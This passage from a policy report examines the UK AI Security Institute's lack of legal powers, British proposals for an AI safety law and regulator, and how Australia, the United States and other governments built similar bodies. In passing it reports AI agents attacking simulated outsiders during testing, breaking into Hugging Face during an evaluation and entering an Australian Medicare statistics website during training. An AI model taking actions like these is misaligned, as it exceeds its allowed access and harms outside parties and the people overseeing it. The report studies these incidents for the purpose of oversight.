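The institute cannot compel a developer to provide a model or repair a fault its testers find, and it cannot stop the release if a repair fails. It can warn the company, tell ministers or publish its findings.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates the last limit. The institute tested the model before release and saw it attack simulated outsiders, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI may have been right, since the public version has safeguards that the institute had turned off for its tests. But the decision was OpenAI's to make, and OpenAI stood to earn money from the launch.

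The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that "AISI is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that a company cooperating voluntarily can still withhold a new model until launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when the government's view of a model's safety differs from its own. The institute and Anthropic already disagree, for example, about whether better training explains why Mythos 5.1 attacks outsiders less often than Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic can keep selling the model whoever is right.

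### The proposals for a law

Before the 2024 election, MPs recommended that ministers be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Labour, which won the election, had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords complained that the plan had "stalled", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

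In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was mainly concerned with how organisations use AI on people, for example to profile prisoners or flag workers for discipline. It wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, argued for a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

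*Guardrails for growth* is closer to the institute's work. In it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI safety bill and a regulator separate from the institute, and listed ten gaps in British law and policy. The examples in the table do not come from the committee.

| Gap listed by the committee | An example of the problem |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | OpenAI sets its own threshold for a "Critical" cyber risk |
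| No statutory powers for model access | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The institute couldn't check OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5 |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation |
| No required proof of safety before release | Developers choose which test results to publish |
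| No mandatory incident reporting | Companies had a choice about disclosing the incidents of summer 2026 |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | OpenAI alone decided whether to launch GPT-6 Astra |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model |
| Weak liability and redress | Developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models |
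| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Former AI company staff have had to go public with their concerns |

A right of access would directly close only the second gap, though it would make the third easier to close. It would do little about open-weight models, because anyone can already test those after release. The danger with those models is that a developer releases one it should have kept private, and only a power to block the release would prevent that.

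The committee proposed combining five approaches rather than relying on one law: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most flexible of these, because Parliament wouldn't have to predict how each new model might go wrong. But companies would need to know how much prevention was enough, so somebody would still have to define acceptable risk, which is the first gap on the list.

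### A separate regulator or a stronger institute

Giving the powers to the institute looks simpler than giving them to a second body, because the institute already has the testers, the equipment and years of experience with the companies. A second body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, on similar pay, and would probably still depend on the institute's tests. But the institute has no separate legal existence, so Parliament would have to make it a legal body or give the powers to a minister who acts on its advice.

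There are good reasons to keep testing separate from regulation. The institute helps developers improve their safeguards, sometimes through weekly meetings over several months. If it also had to rule on whether those safeguards were adequate, it would partly be judging its own work. A company might also be less willing to show unfinished models to staff who could fine it for what they found. And a regulator has to give reasons that will stand up in court. That work requires different skills from finding a jailbreak and would take up researchers' time.

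The July incident is another reason for a regulator with authority over dangerous testing. The institute led the investigation into its own test, though it agreed to an outside review. A regulator could have investigated without relying on the institute to share its records voluntarily. The regulator would also need to be independent of the Prime Minister's office, since ministers who want AI investment may not welcome a decision to block a popular product.

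The MPs wrote that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The institute would then measure the risk, the government would set the limit and the regulator would enforce it. Separating these roles wouldn't completely remove the problem of trust, because developers would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator. The law would therefore need to specify when the institute must pass them on. If the rule covered only serious faults that hadn't been fixed, the institute's current confidential work could continue.

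### Regulation at the point of use

The government's usual answer has been to regulate AI where people use it. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the department that Kyle had led, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she didn't offer the institute any new powers.

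Relying on sector regulators makes sense for many products. A medical regulator knows more about a diagnostic tool than an AI tester does, and the same model may be harmless in a spelling checker and risky in a hospital. But this approach works badly for the dangers the institute studies. A criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a company is unlikely to answer to any sector's regulator, and a model may be dangerous before it has any customers. In July 2026, the agents attacked outsiders during testing.

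Existing regulators can still take some action. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after that summer's incidents, according to IT Pro's *Reports*, but its powers concern personal data. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that businesses using AI often have fewer resources than the developers and are badly placed to spot risks, so rules that apply only to those businesses can miss the company best able to prevent harm.

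Ministers later became more open to making testing compulsory. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it would help keep the public safe, IT Pro reported. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not commit the government to any of them, and three weeks later officials still couldn't tell MPs how or when it would act.

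### Would a law be too slow?

Speed was an argument for starting without a law. A minister told MPs in 2023 that legislation took about a year on average, while the next models would arrive within six months, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The minister also accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. The argument was reasonable at the time, and the institute was testing models within months. But three years have now passed, well over the average time the minister gave for passing a law.

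Narayan has made a better version of the argument. He told peers and MPs that the government was first building expertise through the institute and would then regulate quickly where things went wrong. According to another UK Parliament transcript, he doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit a fast-moving technology. The institute's tests support him. Its hacking challenges became almost too easy for the best models within about a year of a model first solving an expert-level one, so a law that named particular tests or scores would soon have been useless.

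A law can avoid becoming obsolete by setting out powers and leaving the technical details to standards that officials can update. A right to test a model before release, for example, would still apply when the tests change. According to Parallel Parliament, a member of the House of Lords argued in a debate on 4 June 2026 that Britain already had the knowledge and legislative experience to act. That argument is convincing for access and incident reporting, which don't require a perfect test, but less so for a power to stop a release, because a regulator would need evidence that a model was too dangerous, and the science often can't provide it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* accepted that a new frontier AI regulator might eventually be needed, but noted a debate about whether to wait while safety standards were immature.

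### Would compulsion cost trust or access?

Companies have voluntarily given the institute more than a cautious lawyer would advise, including unfinished models and versions without safeguards. They might share less in response to a legal demand. This is the best argument for keeping a voluntary arrangement alongside any law. It is a weaker argument against having a law, because under the voluntary arrangement the institute didn't get the right configuration of GPT-5.5 in time to check the repair, or Mythos 5.1 before launch.

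At least one developer has asked for compulsory rules. In September 2026 OpenAI urged the US Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It is hard to argue that such rules would necessarily destroy the trust of a company that wants them. However, OpenAI was asking its own government for national rules, and it may be much less keen on separate British ones. Byrne also described "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be.

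Losing access to American models is the more serious risk. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If a British law were too demanding, a company could delay its products in Britain or refuse to sell them there. The White House could also tell the company not to comply. The Tony Blair Institute wanted British rules to be consistent with American and European ones as far as possible, which would reduce this risk but give Britain less freedom to set its own.

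Europe's experience gives ministers some support. The European Union has binding AI rules, some of which took effect in August 2026, yet its cybersecurity agency started testing Mythos 5 only in September, well after the British institute. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that agency isn't the main enforcer of the EU's AI law, but it suggests that a law doesn't guarantee early access and that Britain's good relations with the companies have helped.

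Those relations didn't protect Britain in September, when the institute lost early access to some American models even though it had no legal powers that could have provoked the loss. So avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee access. Britain could limit the risk by making pre-release testing a condition of selling a frontier model in the country, with an exception when a foreign government forbids the developer to share it. The exception would leave Britain dependent on Washington, as it is now, but a company could no longer withhold a model simply because it preferred to.

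## What other governments copied

Several governments have set up bodies that resemble the AI Security Institute, but hardly any of these bodies can test a model before its release. The New York Times profile, which called the institute's work a blueprint, listed seven countries with similar institutes without distinguishing having an institute from being able to do such testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that ten other countries had set up such organisations, often with British help. Their source is Britain's announcement of an international network of institutes, which governments agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024. Britain's ten partners in that agreement were nine countries and the European Union, and several of them, including Australia, Canada and France, had no institute at the time.

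A government can copy four parts of the British institute. Its name and form, a research unit inside a ministry with no power over companies, are the easiest to copy. Its software and methods are also easy to copy, since anyone can download Inspect, its testing toolkit. Technical testing by the government's own staff is more expensive, because it means paying people who could work for an AI company. Pre-release access to models depends on the consent of the companies and, since 2026, of the White House.

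Similarity to the UK institute is weak evidence that another government copied it, because governments with the same problem may arrive at the same answer separately. The evidence is stronger when a minister says the government followed Britain, or when the timing is consistent with copying.

### Australia's institute

The profile's evidence that other governments copied the institute comes from Australia. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney said that the British institute had become a template for others. The Star's text also says that Jade Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders and that Australia opened "its own AI security center" the following year. It doesn't say that the visit led to the centre.

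The visit probably included a policy discussion that Shen's centre held for 60 experts in Sydney on 7 May 2025. The United States Studies Centre's record of the day, *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI*, includes photographs of Leung and of Meghan Quinn, the head of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. That department helped sponsor the event and now runs the Australian institute, so Leung had access to the relevant officials. But the participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, so people who weren't there can't tell what she advised.

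Australia had also promised to create an institute a year before Leung's visit, when it signed the Seoul agreement in May 2024. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), published a month before the Sydney event, criticized Australia as the only signatory that hadn't kept its commitment. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, cited the same commitment when he discussed plans for the institute with journalists, according to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Leung's visit is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the decision, though Britain may still have influenced it as co-host of the Seoul summit.

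The best evidence of copying comes from Ayres, the Australian minister. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres told a Senate committee the government was deliberately setting up its institute "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", inside the relevant department, and that it would give advice rather than regulate. By his account, Australia copied the form of both institutes.

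That form suited the Australian government, which was backing away from binding rules and could point to Britain as a country with a respected institute and no such rules. Australia's institute replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was supposed to develop mandatory guardrails for AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, left existing regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, as British ministers had done.

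Australia's institute has a much smaller budget than the British one, with A$29.9 million over four years and only A$3.5 million of that in the first. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives a slightly lower total and compares it with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, more than 15 times as much. Singapore's institute also gets more, at around A$11 million a year against Australia's average of about A$7.5 million.

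The profile was also a little early in saying that the Australian institute had opened. On 25 May, the day after the profile appeared, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established". The institute did have a head, Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, and was recruiting more staff.

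By July, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton was calling it "a national testing capability". Its first publication, a study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact, came out in August, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The department had commissioned it from another body, the Gradient Institute. The study may well be useful, but the British institute became known for having its own staff attack and measure models.

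Australia's AI Safety Institute also has a wider job than its British counterpart. Its website lists three goals: testing new models and applications, helping regulators respond to AI harms, and shaping AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. Conroy plans to work on harms that already affect Australians, particularly the most vulnerable, as well as on frontier risks. Britain narrowed its institute's focus in 2025, so the Australian institute is closer to the British one of 2023 than to the one Leung worked for when she visited. Covering more subjects with much less money will be difficult, though the institute can draw on the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of GCHQ, and CSIRO, the national science agency.

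### The agreement with Britain

The memorandum that the two countries signed on 25 May commits them to share information about AI's abilities and how to test them, to do joint research, and to support the international network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes may exchange staff. These exchanges could be the most valuable part for Australia, because people learn to attack a model's safeguards mostly by doing it.

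Neither government's summary mentions letting Australian testers use the unreleased models that Britain receives. Britain probably couldn't offer this without the developers' permission. The Australian institute has its own memorandums on safety and security with frontier AI companies, but its website doesn't say whether they include early access.

Charlton and Ayres called the British institute "world-leading" in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. Ministers tend to praise a partner when they sign an agreement, so this is weaker evidence than what Ayres told the Senate. Australia had also signed an agreement with Canada in March, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). The newer institutes are evidently making their own agreements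 with each other.

### Australia plans a regulator

In November 2026 Australia went further than Britain because an OpenAI agent had got into a government website on 18 June. The website holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

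On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new regulator that could fine AI companies. According to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), developers would have to build security into every stage of making a model, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the AI Safety Institute would do the independent testing in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Albanese calling the safeguards "mandatory".

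This division of work is close to what a House of Commons committee recommended for Britain eight days later. If Australia's parliament passes the law, the Australian institute will have legal backing that the British one lacks. It would still have a small fraction of the British institute's budget, and American companies might not cooperate.

The breach also exposed a limit of the British approach. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the company's models accessed the websites during internal training and evaluation. An institute that receives a model shortly before release can't prevent a breach that happens while the developer is still building the model. A legal duty to report incidents wouldn't have prevented the breach either, but Australia would have known about it months sooner.

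Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", although the European Union already had an AI law. An Associated Press report published by ABC News compares the planned regulator with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an online safety office created in 2015. Australia therefore had its own example to follow, arguably a more relevant one than anything in Britain.

### The United States

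The American and British governments both announced AI Safety Institutes in November 2023, too close together for either to have copied the other's. Britain's taskforce, which had been running since the spring, may have given the Americans ideas. The two institutes worked as partners over the next year.

The Americans put their institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mainly develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task that nobody had given the British institute. Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", a reason Britain had not given when it dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four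 months earlier. In October 2026 the American body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

The New York Times accurately described the US vetting rules under discussion in May 2026 as having "some similarities" to the British approach. On 5 May, the Commerce Department had announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

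It was less of a change for CAISI. The new agreements built on earlier partnerships that the administration had renegotiated, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, and the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The Miami Herald linked some of the new interest in oversight to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which is a simpler explanation than British influence. Britain may still have contributed indirectly, because it published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of the announcement, and American officials who wanted an independent opinion could have used it.

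The public learned little about the new agreements. ARY News reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the announcement disappeared from the government's website within a week and that its link later led to CAISI's home page. The government did not immediately explain why.

The White House was even more secretive about the voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model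 evaluation framework*, confirmed that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in September.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a US framework under which developers can offer the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The standards for evaluating them are classified. In Britain, too, companies volunteer their models for government specialists to test before release. But the British institute also studies biological weapons, persuasion and models' behaviour, and publishes many of its methods. Critics in the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* argue that, judging by leaks, the US framework leaves out many of the main concerns about AI safety. While the text is secret, outsiders can't properly assess that criticism and other governments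 can't copy the framework.

The biggest difference between CAISI and the British institute is how much pressure their governments can put on developers. The White House has used export controls against Anthropic and asked developers to withhold models from British testers. An American company that declines a voluntary test therefore has to consider what else the administration might do. Britain has no comparable means of pressure on companies based in California. CAISI itself is formally as weak as the British institute. Its duties have no basis in statute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

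This may help explain how CAISI has managed on so little money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes its funding as precarious, but its evaluations as rigorous and its reputation with companies as strong. CAISI can also call on other agencies. More than ten take part in a taskforce it leads on AI and national security, according to NIST.

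### Seven other bodies

Narayan said in August that only the United States had pre-release access comparable to Britain's. If that was right, none of the bodies in this table has comparable access.

| Body | Power over developers | Own testing | Access before release | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (February 2024) | None | Mainly joint tests with other institutes | Not comparable to Britain's | About 23 staff in 2024 |
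| Singapore (May 2024) | None | University research centre; joint tests | Not comparable to Britain's | S$10 million a year |
| Canada (November 2024) | None | With a national research institute; joint tests | Not comparable to Britain's | C$50 million over five years |
| France (January 2025) | None | Through existing bodies, such as the national measurement laboratory | Not comparable to Britain's | Unclear |
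| India (January 2025) | None | Through universities and other partners | Not comparable to Britain's | Possibly 200 million rupees to start |
| China | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear for Chinese models | Unclear |
| EU AI Office (May 2024) | Can demand information, require changes and impose fines | Can evaluate models itself | Not comparable to Britain's | Recruiting heavily in July 2026 |

These countries have mostly copied the name and the lack of legal power. Singapore gave the name to its Digital Trust Centre, which began in June 2022, 17 months before the British institute opened. In 2024, Japan's institute had fewer than a quarter as many people as the British one now has technical staff. France and India spread the work across existing organisations, which is cheaper than hiring a hundred specialists but makes it harder to build one experienced team.

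China is the weakest example for the claim that the UK institute served as a blueprint. The Strategist reported in 2025 that China had created an institute and signalled that it wanted to work with the Western network. But China's internet regulator already requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, so the state had a much stronger form of control before it had an institute.

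The main alternative to the British approach, which does not penalize developers for ignoring warnings, is the European Union's. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require developers to reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

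The EU's powers apply to companies whose models are on the European market, so they don't guarantee that officials will see a model before its launch. They also work best for a large market. A company would lose a lot of customers by leaving the EU, but it might not release some products in a smaller country that made the same demands. Australia's planned law will test how much a country with a market of its size can demand.

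### The international network

The institutes that agreed in Seoul to form a network have since tested models together. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, the exercises were meant to improve how countries test general-purpose models, check how AI works in different languages, and assess the risks from AI agents, including data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. The exercise on agents took place in July 2025.

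These exercises were meant to improve measurement, not to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. Britain would struggle to do some of this alone, such as the work on languages. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail to block the same request in Japanese or Swahili, and testers need fluent speakers to check. Japan and Singapore belong to the network, and Kenya has agreed to join.

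Cooperation is harder when it involves weaknesses in models. According to the United States Studies Centre's record of the Sydney discussion, even like-minded countries would probably limit their collaboration, because the same AI can serve both civilian and military purposes. Reports on jailbreaks are also risky to share, since every partner that receives one could leak it.

In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which probably made membership easier for an American body that had also dropped the word. The new name also described the work more accurately, since the members had been comparing methods rather than trying to agree on rules.

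Britain's influence is easiest to see in these methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use Inspect, and the British institute has published a guide for governments that want to build something similar. Countries can use Inspect and the guide without agreeing on regulation.

### What is hard to copy

Britain funded its taskforce in early 2023, when hardly any other government was trying to hire people to test frontier models. A country that starts now has to compete with AI companies, independent evaluators and other governments for the same specialists. It also has to persuade developers to deal with one more tester.

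Developers have good reason to be reluctant to share unreleased models with more governments. Each one adds another place from which someone could steal the model and more questions to answer in the weeks before a launch. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in April 2024 that many companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common testing procedures. If differences between two testers were already a problem, differences among ten would be a much bigger one. Britain therefore has its access partly because it started early, and other countries can't all get the same access.

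London's workforce is another advantage. The institute could hire quickly partly because many of the people it needed already lived nearby. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a wider group of organisations that includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and the technology company Faculty. They say British AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, provides 12,500 jobs. They also say this group grew up around the institute and the Bletchley Park summit, but Faculty and the Centre for the Governance of AI are both older than the institute.

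Personal ties to AI companies are the hardest part of the model to copy. The institute's early leaders included people who had worked at these companies or invested in them, so they knew whom to call and what to ask for. A government that copied these ties would also have to deal with the conflicts of interest that come with them.

Other governments can buy some of this. Britain announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024 to be closer to the companies, and any government with the money could do the same. Australia already has what Weatherall calls "extraordinarily skilled AI safety researchers", who could start by testing open-weight models.

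A smaller country could also specialise, for example in testing models in its own languages, and rely on partners for early warnings about unreleased models. Gaps in its partners' access to models would then affect it too. A government that depended on Britain would have received no British test results for Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, because the British institute didn't have the model either.
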